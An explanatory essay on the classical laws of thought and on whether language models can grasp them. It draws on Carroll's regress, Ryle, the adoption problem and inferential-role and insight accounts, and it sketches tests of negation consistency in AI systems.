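# Whether AI systems can grasp logical laws such as non-contradiction or only reproduce their definitions

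## What do the three laws say, and what is being asked about AI systems?

The law of identity, the law of non-contradiction and the law of excluded middle are three principles of classical logic, the system that most university courses teach. Philosophers used to call them the "laws of thought". That label is dated because modern logicians derive the three as theorems alongside many others instead of treating them as the foundation of logic, and a minority of logicians reject one or another of them. An AI chatbot can recite all three, but people disagree about whether it understands them and about what understanding a logical law would consist of.

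### The three laws

The law of identity is that everything is identical with itself, or a = a. Wittgenstein thought that to say this of a thing is to say nothing. The letter a stands for a thing here, whereas the other two laws concern whole statements. But comparing statements also depends on identity, because "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" contradict each other only if both are about the same door. Leibniz even treated identity and non-contradiction as a single axiom.

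The law of non-contradiction is that a statement and its negation are not both true. In symbols, it is ¬(p ∧ ¬p), where p is any statement, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". If p is "the door is locked", then the door is not both locked and not locked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) lists three versions from Aristotle. The first is about things, and holds that nothing can both have and lack a property at the same time and in the same respect. The second is about statements, and holds that opposite assertions are not true together. The third is about minds, and holds that nobody can believe that the same thing is and is not. A door that is locked at noon and unlocked at one does not violate the law, because the times differ. Neither does a door with its bolt closed and its latch open, if "locked" refers to the bolt in one sentence and the latch in the other.

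The law of excluded middle is that either a statement or its negation is true, written p ∨ ¬p, where ∨ means "or". Either the door is locked or it is not, whether or not anyone has checked.

Non-contradiction allows at most one of a statement and its negation to be true, and excluded middle requires at least one to be true. The two laws differ on pairs that are opposed without being negations of each other. "The door is locked" and "the door is wide open" cannot both be true, but both are false of a door that is shut and unlocked. Logicians call such statements contraries, and they call a statement and its exact negation contradictories. Non-contradiction applies to both kinds of pair but excluded middle applies only to contradictories, so a person can consistently reject both "locked" and "wide open", but not both "locked" and "not locked".

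Excluded middle is also easy to confuse with bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, because the everyday wording of the law blurs the two. Aristotle's example of a sea battle shows the difference. On one reading of Aristotle, if the future is open, neither "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" nor its negation is true yet. But "either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there will not" already seems necessarily true. Supervaluationist logics keep excluded middle and give up bivalence. They count a statement as true when it is true on every way of settling what is still open, so the whole "or" statement is true even though neither half has a truth value.

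### Negation and explosion

In classical logic, negation is an operator that switches true to false and false to true. Applying it twice gives ¬¬p, which has the same truth value as p. This rule and the ordinary meanings of "and" and "or" are enough to check two of the laws with a small truth table.

| p | ¬p | p ∧ ¬p | p ∨ ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |

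The third column never contains "true", which is non-contradiction. The fourth never contains "false", which is excluded middle.

English "not" is more ambiguous than negation in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) collects many of the complications. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left or that somebody stayed. Bertrand Russell found two readings of "the king of France is not bald". It can mean that France has a king who isn't bald, which is false, or that there is no bald king of France, which is true. "The garage door is not locked" is ambiguous in the same way when the house has no garage. Anyone who tests a speaker or a machine for contradictions has to rule out these ambiguities first, because someone who accepts both "A" and "not A" may have read "not" in a way that doesn't contradict "A".

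Logicians care so much about contradictions because, in classical logic, one contradiction is enough to prove anything. The argument is short, and *Paraconsistent Logics* traces it to the twelfth century. Suppose somebody accepts both sentences about the door.

1. The door is not locked. (Accepted.)
2. The door is not locked, or there are trees on the moon. (From 1, because an "or" statement is true if either half is.)
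3. The door is locked. (Accepted.)
4. There are trees on the moon. (From 2 and 3, because 3 rules out the first half of 2, which leaves the second.)

From ¬p we can infer ¬p ∨ q, and from that together with p we can infer q, whatever q is. Logicians call this explosion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* lists it among the valid inferences of classical logic, though paraconsistent logicians reject it. Explosion does not depend on the law of excluded middle, since intuitionist logic does not affirm that law but is also explosive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes.

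In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, whereas only some statements follow from an ordinary falsehood. But a person who finds two conflicting notes about a door goes and looks at the door, rather than concluding that there are trees on the moon. What follows from a set of statements is evidently different from what a sensible person does on noticing that they conflict.

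### From truth to belief

Under the law of non-contradiction, "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" cannot both be true, whatever anyone believes. A rule against accepting both statements is a rule about belief, and it needs its own argument. The philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote that logical principles "are not directly rules of belief revision". Much of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* covers his challenge and the replies to it.

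A natural reason not to believe contradictions is that belief aims at truth. If p and ¬p cannot both be true, anyone who believes both is certain to be wrong about one of them. That supports a narrow norm against believing a statement and its negation at the same time. A wider norm, that all of a person's beliefs be consistent taken together, is harder to defend. A contradiction buried in a large set of beliefs may be beyond anyone's power to detect. The preface paradox raises a second problem. Someone who has written a carefully researched book believes each claim in it, but also believes that at least one of the claims is wrong, because books usually contain errors. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet it seems unreasonable to give up any of them. The paradox does not count against the narrow norm, since the writer never believes a particular claim along with its own negation. Paired questions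 about a door test the narrow norm.

Niko Kolodny doubts that even the narrow norm is basic. Somebody who believes both p and ¬p has at least one belief that the evidence does not support, and on his view that is the only fault. Suppose the evidence shows that a door is locked. A person who believes both "locked" and "not locked" could end the contradiction by keeping only "not locked", but would then be consistent and wrong. The same can happen with AI systems. Developers can train a model with a consistency penalty, a term in the training objective that raises the loss when answers contradict each other, but consistent answers can still all be false.

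Belief also comes in degrees, and here the norm takes a numerical form. Hartry Field proposed that if n premises entail a conclusion, a person's confidence in the conclusion should be at least the sum of their confidence in the premises, minus (n − 1). Let the two premises be p and ¬p. By explosion they entail everything, including some statement in which the person has no confidence at all. So

0 ≥ cr(p) + cr(¬p) − 1,

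where cr stands for degree of confidence, and the two degrees can add up to at most 1. Excluded middle supplies the other half. As a logical truth p ∨ ¬p deserves confidence 1, and in standard probability theory an "or" statement never gets more than its two halves add up to, so the sum must be at least 1. It is therefore exactly 1. Somebody who is 90% confident that the door is locked and 40% confident that it is not has gone wrong on the non-contradiction side. At 30% and 20% the fault is on the excluded-middle side. At 50% and 50% there is no fault, and there is none in declining to answer either, since withholding assent from a statement is different from rejecting it.

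A system has negation consistency if it gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, or probabilities that add up to one. Researchers can measure this without first deciding whether the system has beliefs, because assertions should be consistent too. If a set of assertions is inconsistent, at least one of them is false and a reader cannot use the whole set as evidence, whatever produced it.

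### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions and follow instructions. They first split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the text is "she turned the key and the door was locked" and the network gave "locked" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that point is about 0.69. If the probability was 0.9, the loss is about 0.11.

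This objective does not refer to truth or contradiction. A network that predicts well may still pick up regularities in the text that bear on both. In most stories, for example, a locked door stays locked until somebody unlocks it. But the text also contains lies, disagreements and novels with continuity errors. Almost all current language models are transformers, a network design that turns a sequence of tokens into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. Nobody gives a transformer an explicit inventory of concepts that includes "contradiction", as *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) notes, so any such concept it has was acquired in training.

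In further training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum. When a user asks something, the network computes probabilities for the next token. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many recent models write out a long stretch of working before the final answer. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers, so a single pair of contradictory answers is weak evidence of anything.

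Researchers can often look at the probabilities directly. Suppose a model is given a short text about a door and then the question "Is this statement true: the door is locked? Answer yes or no." In this invented example, just before the model picks a token, "yes" has probability 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.72 by 0.72 + 0.08 gives 0.9 for "yes". For "the door is not locked", the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.45, which gives 0.4 for "yes". The two values add up to 1.3, and the excess of 0.3 over 1 measures the inconsistency. The question asks whether a statement is true because "no" in reply to "Is the door not locked?" can mean either that the door is locked or that it is not.

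That 0.9 is the probability of a word after a particular prompt, and reading it as the model's confidence about the door is an interpretation. It may shift if the researcher rephrases the text or swaps the order of "yes" and "no". If the model writes out its working before answering, the number also depends on the working from that run, so the researcher may do better to ask many times and count how often the answer is "yes".

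### Four things a model might do

Suppose a caretaker's log reads: "Anna locked the front door at six. Nobody has touched it since." A model might do at least four things here with the law of non-contradiction, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

When asked to define the law of non-contradiction, a model might reply that a statement and its negation are not both true, perhaps adding the formula and a sentence on Aristotle. Such definitions are common in training text, so a correct reply is weak evidence of anything more than memorization.

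An AI system might apply the law of non-contradiction to a new case. Suppose a guard reports that the front door was locked at nine, and a cleaner reports that it was not locked at nine. They can't both be right, but the useful questions are variants of this case. If the cleaner was there at ten, or meant the back door, both reports could be true. If the cleaner instead reported that the door was "wide open", the question is whether both could be wrong, and they could if the door was shut but unlocked. A model that treats every "not" as a sign of contradiction will fail on these variants.

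An AI system might comply with the law of non-contradiction across many answers. Compliance means output that satisfies a logical law, whatever produces it. To test for it, a researcher asks in one conversation whether the door is locked and in another whether it is not locked, without mentioning the law. The researcher repeats this in other words and with hundreds of other doors, then counts the contradictions. A very simple program can comply. If it answers "yes" to every sentence without a "not" and "no" to every sentence with one, it will never contradict itself on such pairs, even if it has not read the log.

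Alternatively, a system might see why the law of non-contradiction holds. "The door is not locked" is true in exactly the situations in which "the door is locked" is not, so the two can never be true together. As the table above shows, the same goes for any other statement and its negation. But a model can recite this explanation just as it can recite the law. A proof would not help much either. Aristotle held that the law cannot be demonstrated, because every demonstration has to start somewhere, and he thought that people who asked for a demonstration lacked education. He argued instead that anyone who denies the law has to accept it as soon as they assert anything, since without it "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked" would be indistinguishable and there would be no arguing about either. He compared an opponent who asserts nothing to a vegetable. Language models produce many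 sentences, but it is debatable whether they assert anything by them.

People can also have one of these abilities without the other. Someone who is told that Ann is at the museum or at the concert, and then that she is not at the museum, will conclude that she is at the concert, even if they have never heard of the rule that justifies this inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a reasoner can be sensitive to a logical rule without being able to state it. A student can also state the rule in an exam and break it afterwards. To grasp a law is to understand it, as opposed to reciting it or merely complying with it. The dispute is over whether this takes some insight into why the law holds or only dependable use of it.

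## Why is stating a logical law not enough to reason by it?

Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short comic dialogue called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in 1895. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but not its conclusion. Achilles offers him one logical principle after another, and the Tortoise agrees to each but still doesn't draw the conclusion.

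### Achilles' notebook

The argument comes from Euclid. Achilles writes two premises and a conclusion in his notebook:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but says he does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks him to accept that as well, and the Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes it down:

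- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The argument now has three premises, and the Tortoise asks why he must accept Z. Achilles replies that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" statement, which somebody might fail to see, so Achilles writes it down as D. He then says that logic will take the Tortoise "by the throat" and force him to accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to write that down too, as E. Some months later Achilles is still writing, with a thousand and one steps recorded and several million to come.

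Everything Achilles adds is true, but he adds it as a premise, and a premise is something to reason from. To get from A, B and C to Z, the Tortoise has to use modus ponens, the rule that lets anyone who accepts p and "if p then q" infer q. Writing modus ponens down doesn't help, because the Tortoise would have to use modus ponens to apply the written rule. An ordinary reader of Euclid goes straight from A and B to Z without needing C. Similarly, typing the sentence "this cell is the sum of the column" into a spreadsheet cell doesn't make the program add anything up, because the program computes the sum only when someone enters a formula that it executes.

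### The pupil who knows every rule

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle turned Carroll's puzzle into an argument about intelligence in general. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil learns this and recites it along with the premises, but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. "He considers reasons, but he fails to reason," Ryle wrote. The teacher then supplies another "if" statement, and so on.

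According to Ryle, the teacher mistakenly treated knowing how to reason as knowing some extra truths. Knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from accepting some facts to accepting others. People show this knowledge by making valid inferences and by avoiding, detecting and correcting fallacies. Reciting the rule is a separate skill. Ryle thought that logicians got their formulas by studying people who could already argue, and that the formulas are mainly useful to learners.

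Ryle's chess example shows why giving someone more information does not ensure that they can apply it. A weak player may memorise every rule and tactical maxim a strong player can think to tell him and still play badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see how it applies to the position. Someone who objects that he doesn't *really* know the maxims concedes Ryle's point if really knowing a maxim includes being able to apply it.

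Another response is that good reasoners know the formulas "implicitly". Ryle considered this an evasion, since someone could have the implicit knowledge and still be a fool in practice. He returned to these themes in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* accepts a harmless version of the idea, in which tacit rules are lessons that people no longer rehearse because training has taught them to act accordingly and catch their own errors.

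Ryle's own account of logical competence is more controversial than his use of the regress. He held that this competence is a skill, a disposition that shows itself in many ways. Besson, in *Knowing how to reason logically*, argues that this does not capture how ordinary reasoners exercise their knowledge. Even if she is right, the teacher still faces the regress, because somebody has to apply each new truth.

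### The adoption problem

W. V. Quine argued that logical laws are hypotheses that people could in principle revise in the light of experience, and Hilary Putnam proposed a "quantum logic" to make sense of quantum mechanics. In a 1974 lecture, published as *The Question of Logic* (Kripke, 2024), Saul Kripke drew on Carroll's dialogue to object that nobody can adopt a logic as they would a scientific theory, because formulating and evaluating any theory already requires logic.

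Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the adoption problem. She claims that nobody can adopt certain basic logical principles, since people who already infer in accordance with them don't need to adopt them and everyone else is unable to. In *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, she defines adopting a principle as accepting it and then, because of that acceptance, developing a practice of inferring in accordance with it.

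Her main example is Harry, a man who has never used universal instantiation, the rule for inferring "this raven is black" from "all ravens are black".

1. Harry accepts that all ravens are black, but draws no conclusion about the raven in front of him.
2. A friend tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. Harry trusts the friend and accepts this.
3. To use what he has just heard, he has to apply it to the statement about ravens. He must go from "*every* universal statement implies its instances" to "*this* universal statement implies its instances".
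4. That is a step from "all" to an instance, which is the step Harry does not make.

If somebody does not already reason this way, Kripke said, "telling him that it was true would do him no good". Harry is stuck at the first application, so there is no infinite regress. Lixandru's 2025 master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem*, also points out that the Tortoise knows exactly what Achilles wants and refuses to do it, while Harry is willing but unable.

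Modus ponens raises the same problem. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, illustrate rule-following with castling in chess, which a player may do if certain conditions hold. On one natural picture, the player applies the general rule to the position on the board, checks the conditions, and infers that castling is allowed. That takes universal instantiation and then modus ponens. A person who has both can learn castling from a book, but a person who lacks either one cannot learn it that way, because any statement of it will also be a general "if" statement.

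### Does the problem extend to non-contradiction?

Universal instantiation and modus ponens are the standard examples of logical principles said to be impossible to adopt. Lixandru reports that Kripke also included the law of non-contradiction. But Boghossian and Wright observe that the original argument does not cover every basic rule. Even if it succeeds, someone who already has universal instantiation and modus ponens might still be able to adopt rules for negation.

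Suppose Nora reasons normally except that she sees nothing wrong with accepting both "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked". A friend tells her that a statement and its negation are never both true. She agrees, and since she can apply a general claim to a particular case, she concludes that the door is not both locked and not locked. To connect this conclusion to her two original beliefs, she has to join them into "the door is locked and not locked". Logicians call this step adjunction. In a 2021 talk for the Saul Kripke Center's *Young Scholars Series*, Peter Susanszky examined whether anyone could adopt it. Even if Nora can, she then holds "the door is locked and not locked" together with its negation. She sees nothing wrong with holding a statement together with its negation, so hearing the law adds to her beliefs without making her give up any.

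An instruction might work better than the law, such as "if you accept a statement, do not accept its negation". If Nora fails to see contradictions only in descriptions of the world, she could follow this instruction. Having accepted "the door is locked", she would drop "the door is not locked". But if she also sees no conflict between "accept it" and "do not accept it", the instruction will help her no more than the law did, because following it requires her to already understand "not".

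Boghossian and Wright develop a second adoption problem. Any adequate explanation of a basic logical word has to use that word or an equivalent, and a learner can only interpret the explanation with the understanding she already has. If that understanding already commits her to the rule, she is not adopting anything new. If it doesn't, she cannot learn from the explanation what is new about the rule. They think this could affect all the standard connectives, including negation in any language that treats it as basic. This version does apply to non-contradiction, and it fits with Aristotle's view that the law cannot be demonstrated.

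The law of identity, "Everything is identical with itself", is a universal statement, so Harry could accept it without concluding that the front door is identical with itself. The law of excluded middle seems easier to reason without. In *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, Williamson recalls Oxford contemporaries who apparently adopted intuitionist logic, which lacks that law, though Kripke denies that intuitionists have adopted an alternative to classical logic. In any case, they gave up a principle, which is easier to imagine than starting to use one after hearing it.

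### Replies to the adoption problem

*The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* reports that philosophers have not settled exactly what the argument concludes. One reply rejects its assumption about how people follow rules. If people had to infer from a rule that they may make an inference, each inference would require another before it, and they would never finish. Boghossian and Wright conclude that anyone who thinks of inference as following rules must allow that a rule can sometimes guide a person directly. In their example, a tennis player who decides to come to the net on his first serve and stay back on his second can act on this plan throughout a match without deducing each time what it requires. If Harry could take up universal instantiation in the same way, the original argument would fail, but Boghossian and Wright's own problem would remain, because Harry would still have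 to understand the "all" in the rule.

Lixandru thinks that Harry doesn't understand the rule, because someone who accepts that everything is identical with itself but can't say whether Frank is lacks the concept "all". That would explain why a sentence containing the word doesn't help him. Children learn numbers by learning to count, not from a formal principle, and Lixandru suggests that people could acquire "all" through an activity too. He sketches a game of seeking and finding, based on an idea of the logician Jaakko Hintikka. He thinks this dissolves the problem, but he and Padró agree that telling Harry the rule would not work.

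In *Changing Our Logic*, Devitt and Roberts (2023) defend a Quinean view and reply, in part, that learning a skill takes time. Someone may know every chord in a song and still need months of practice to play it. Padró's definition of adoption excludes such cases because Harry's acceptance of the rule has to be the reason for his new practice. If he gets there by training or conditioning, he has not adopted the rule. Both sides could therefore be right, since Harry might be unable to adopt universal instantiation but still be able to learn it.

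Williamson goes further and treats accepting a rule as largely a matter of dispositions. In his example, a person who assents to the slogan "historical events result from conspiracies" but never prefers a conspiracy to other explanations of a particular event is at best a half-hearted believer. Evidence can change such dispositions, though people can't usually change them at will. Williamson describes a child who has noticed that any number divided by itself is 1 and that 0 divided by any number is 0. The child applies both patterns to 0/0, gets 0 = 1, is alarmed, and restricts both. This is a convincing case of somebody revising a rule by thinking about it, but the revision starts from alarm at 0 = 1, which Nora would not have felt. The child could correct the rules about division because he or she was already sensitive to contradiction.

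### Sentences in the prompt and changes to the network

A language model receives text both in training and in its prompt, and Carroll's regress applies to the prompt. If a developer puts the sentence "a statement and its negation are not both true" at the top of every conversation, it becomes part of the input, like a line in Achilles' notebook. It will improve the answers about doors only if the network already tends to continue text in ways that fit such a sentence. The same is true of the working that many models write out before they answer, because each line is more text and the network's computation still has to supply the step to the next. A model could write that the guard and the cleaner can't both be right, and two lines later rely on both reports.

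Training, by contrast, can make a network more likely to draw an inference without giving it a premise or a rule. For example, in the text "All the doors on the ground floor are locked. The kitchen door is on the ground floor, so it is locked," the network might give the final word a probability of 0.40, which the training program's adjustment then raises to 0.45. This slightly strengthens the network's tendency to go from "all" to an instance, at least for doors. Training text contains many passages in which people draw conclusions from what they have just said, and the program makes such adjustments throughout. A consistency penalty also works this way, since it can make contradictory answers less probable without anyone stating the law of non-contradiction.

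This is the main reply to the claim that a language model could only ever learn to recite logic. It needs a qualification about definitions, because training on a definition also changes the network's dispositions, chiefly its disposition to produce that definition. The adoption problem concerns a learner who understands a definition and derives a new practice from it. It does not rule out a learner acquiring the practice as a side effect of training. Boghossian and Wright see no philosophical difficulty in a community slipping into an inferential practice without guidance, or in a stated rule simply triggering one, "miraculous though that might be". So a model could not gain the ability to reason by understanding and obeying definitions, but experiments are needed to determine whether training on them improves its inference.

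If the reply is right, neither the regress nor the adoption problem proves that language models cannot reason, because the same argument would count against people. Lixandru says that people presumably learn to use "if" by hearing many conditional statements, imitating them and observing their effects on conversations, without anyone first stating modus ponens to them. By Padró's definition, neither a trained model nor a person who picked up logic through practice has adopted any logical law.

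The reply does not establish which dispositions a model has acquired. Training text contains fallacies and contradictions as well as good arguments, and a network lowers its loss by predicting whichever comes next. The model might have acquired universal instantiation as a general ability, or it might have separate habits about doors, ravens and other familiar subjects that happen to give the same answers. Both would do well on common text, so researchers have to test models on unfamiliar cases to tell them apart.

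Even the right disposition to reason by a law may not amount to grasping it. Some philosophers think that following a rule requires being guided by it, while others think the right kind of conformity is enough. Ryle took the dispositional view, but he did not think that just any reliable habit would do, and he distinguished drill from training. A circus seal can be drilled to perform complicated tricks without exercising any intelligence. An army recruit who is trained to read maps learns to judge his own performance, recognise and correct his mistakes, and improve on his instructions. Machine-learning researchers use "training" for any procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, so calling a model trained does not show whether it is more like the seal or the recruit. A low count of contradictions does not show this either, since both drill and training could produce one.

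## What would count as grasping a logical law?

To understand the law of non-contradiction, a reasoner has to understand the word "not". Many philosophers think that understanding "not" means making the right inferences with it. Others say the reasoner must also see why those inferences are valid, or make them for the right reason, and some think that no short list of inferences captures what a competent speaker can do. These accounts imply different tests for an AI system, which could pass some and fail others.

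### Making the right inferences with "not"

McCullagh calls a philosopher an inferential-role theorist if their account implies that, for many concepts, a person has to be committed or disposed to make certain inferences in order to have the concept. Robert Brandom, Christopher Peacocke and Paul Boghossian, in his earlier work, all fit the description. For a logical word, the obvious candidates are its introduction and elimination rules. An introduction rule covers how to arrive at a statement containing the word, and an elimination rule covers what to infer from one. A standard pair for negation is:

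- Introduction: if assuming p leads to a contradiction, drop the assumption and infer ¬p.
- Elimination: from p and ¬p together, infer a contradiction.

Classical logic adds a third rule, which allows a reasoner to go from ¬¬p to p.

Proving the law of non-contradiction requires only the first two, along with the ordinary meaning of "and". Suppose the door is both locked and not locked. We can then infer separately that it is locked and that it is not locked, and by elimination these give a contradiction. By introduction, we can drop the assumption and infer that the door is not both locked and not locked. The proof doesn't depend on what the statement is about or on any remaining premise, so the result holds for every statement. Nora, the imagined reasoner who sees nothing wrong with accepting both sentences about the door, never takes the elimination step, so on this account she does not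 mean negation by "not".

An inferential-role test for a machine would use material that it can't have memorised. Suppose a researcher tells a model that the gate is "morved", a made-up word, whenever the lamp is on, and that the gate is not morved. If the model has the introduction rule, it should conclude that the lamp is not on. If the researcher later adds that the gate *is* morved, the model should object. On Brandom's version, the inferences that matter are those speakers commit themselves to by using a word, and people can fail to make an inference they are committed to. A single missed inference would then count for less, and the model's response to correction would count for more.

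Not every pair of rules defines a usable concept. The logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which lets a reasoner go from A to "A tonk B" and from "A tonk B" to B. With "tonk", "the door is locked" leads to "there are trees on the moon" in two steps. *Blind Reasoning* (2003) is a debate about such cases between Boghossian and Williamson. Boghossian argued that nobody could possess the concept "tonk", because someone prepared to infer anything from anything is no longer recognisably inferring. But he thought people did express complete thoughts with "boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. Its rules lead from "German" to "boche" and from "boche" to "cruel", an inference its users were never entitled to make. So having a concept can require a bad inference, and something else has to explain why the inferences that come with "if" or "not" are good.

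Boghossian's explanation was that people can have the concepts used in most theories without accepting the theories themselves. A physicist who doubts that neutrinos exist can still have the concept, by accepting only that *if* anything fits the theory, neutrinos do. A person cannot do the same with "if", because accepting something only conditionally already requires using "if". Nobody can therefore be blamed for using it unconditionally, and for inferring by modus ponens without further justification. Boghossian called such reasoning "blind but blameless". He thought some set of basic logical words must have this status, but he had no general theory of which ones.

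### Seeing that the law has to hold

Blind reasoning doesn't sound like comprehension, and Boghossian himself gave an example of why always being right isn't enough. In it, someone is told that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and immediately infers that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem shows that this inference is always correct, but a person who had never heard of the proof would have no justification for making it. An AI system that never contradicts itself could similarly lack justification for its inferences.

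Laurence BonJour's remedy is rational insight. He wrote that when he reflects carefully on a valid inference, he is "able simply to see or grasp or apprehend" that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He doesn't work this out from anything else. On this view, a person who grasps non-contradiction sees directly that it has to hold. This fits the experience of finally understanding a proof after following each line mechanically. The view is also old. According to *Proof by refutation*, a chapter on Aristotle's logic, Aristotle thought people apprehend first principles through mental insight, which made it awkward for him that Heraclitus seemed to deny one.

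Boghossian objected that nobody has explained what this insight consists of. People see a door because the door affects their eyes, but a logical relation is abstract and doesn't affect anything. BonJour suggested that when we think about a property such as triangularity, the property itself is somehow present in the thought. Boghossian asked why, in that case, the thought isn't triangular. He also pointed out that triangularity would be present in both the belief that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees and the belief that they add up to 320, so its presence can't justify the first.

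Boghossian's second objection is related to Carroll's regress. Even if insight reveals that modus ponens is valid, a thinker needs modus ponens to apply that discovery to a particular inference. Crispin Wright described a possible reply, without endorsing it. The insight might justify the conclusion directly, as the look of the sky justifies the belief that it is blue. Boghossian thought the gap between the insight and the conclusion was too wide for that. He compared the step to looking at dark clouds and concluding that it will rain, which feels immediate but still involves an inference.

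This account is the hardest to turn into a test. A model's statement that it "just sees" why the law holds is weak evidence, because people have written similar sentences many times. An explanation is better evidence when the model could not have found it ready-made. For example, a researcher could invent an operator called "blick" and a third value, "unsettled", alongside true and false. Blick swaps true and false but leaves "unsettled" as it is, and an "and" or "or" statement is unsettled when both of its halves are. The researcher could then ask whether "p and blick p" can ever be true and whether "p or blick p" is always true. Both answers are no, so blick obeys a version of non-contradiction but not of excluded middle. A model that works this out and traces the difference to the third value has done more than repeat the standard account of "not". BonJour could still reply that the model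 calculated the answer without seeing why it is correct.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian later turned from what justifies an inference to what an inference is. In *What is inference?* (2012), he warned that a correct answer to that question threatened to undermine his own earlier account. He also proposed the "taking condition", under which a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason.

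In his example of a transition that fails the condition, a gloomy character out of a Woody Allen film follows every thought of "I am having so much fun" with "But there is so much suffering in the world". The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he hasn't inferred it. The same distinction applies to giving up a belief. Someone might believe that the front door is not locked, then drop that belief after reading the caretaker's log. They are reasoning if they drop it because they take the log to conflict with it. The contradiction also disappears if reading the log merely distracts them and they forget about the door, but in that case they aren't reasoning.

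Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, applied this to a range of things that people call inference, from explicit proofs to the workings of the visual system. He was interested in transitions in which a thinker bases one belief on another, which can be done well or badly, and for which the thinker is responsible. He excluded machines in a single sentence, because "we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning" and might at best blame their designers, builders or users. He excluded animals as well. The piping plover, a shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular creature once it learns that the creature is harmless. Boghossian doubted that even this is inference, because the bird could not have done otherwise in the relevant sense.

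This argument would settle the question about AI quickly, but it rests on whom people hold responsible and doesn't address how any machine works. The underlying requirement is control over one's own reasoning, and whether a system has that control is partly an empirical question. Boghossian counted children as reasoners partly because adults tell them things like "you mustn't jump to conclusions." Users now say similar things to chatbots, but that doesn't show the criticism is appropriate.

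People make most everyday inferences too quickly to notice taking one thing to support another. Boghossian answered that this taking is often tacit. Similarly, someone who has used a phone for years unlocks it without thinking about the steps, but can recall them when the phone doesn't respond. He also needed to explain where a taking comes from, since a thinker who had to infer it would need another taking first. He came to think that it rests on an intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. That brings him close to the view he had criticised in BonJour. *On the status and sources of the a priori* (2023) calls this his "intuitionistic turn", which is unrelated to intuitionist logic.

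McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reject the requirement. Young children seem to reason, but it is doubtful that they have a concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian's guess is that they acquire a rough notion of "follows from" at around three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality. McHugh and Way also consider a person who infers from a horoscope that they will pass a test, while judging that horoscopes don't support such conclusions. The taking condition would explain why this is very odd, since the person would hold contradictory beliefs about horoscopes. But McHugh and Way think the oddness can be explained without it, because going so badly wrong by one's own standards is irrational in any case. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, likewise argues that the nature of inference can be understood without takings,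 and that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily get by inference.

McHugh and Way's distinction between *taking* something as support and merely *treating* it as support is useful even to those who reject the taking condition. A person treats p as supporting q by behaving in ways that would be appropriate only if p supported q, and can do this without representing the connection. A language model that reads the caretaker's log and then answers "no" to "is it true that the door is not locked?" treats the log as ruling that statement out. To satisfy the taking condition, it would also need an internal state that represents the conflict and helps to produce the "no". The reasoning a model writes out is weak evidence of such a state, since the answer may not depend on that reasoning. Researchers would have to find the internal state, remove it and see whether the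 answer changes.

### A skill that comes in degrees

Ryle's recruit learned to read maps well enough to correct his own mistakes and improve on his instructions. On ability views, grasping a logical law is a skill of this kind, and the important questions are how robust and flexible it is. A skill can also be partial. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, observe that people who excel at logic may be terrible composers, and that we don't conclude from somebody's reasoning errors that they cannot think. They remain agnostic about whether language models think, and object to tests that a model can only pass or fail. For example, it matters whether a model was 51% or 99% confident in a wrong answer. They recommend giving a model the same item several times and in several wordings, and looking at its intermediate steps.

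They also hold a more radical view about understanding in general. Nobody observes another person's understanding, and we attribute it because doing so simplifies a very complicated system and helps us predict what it will do. On this view, describing an AI system as understanding non-contradiction would be justified if the description were useful, as it would be if a user could rely on the system to notice conflicts in unfamiliar documents. An insight theorist will find this evasive, since a description can be useful but false.

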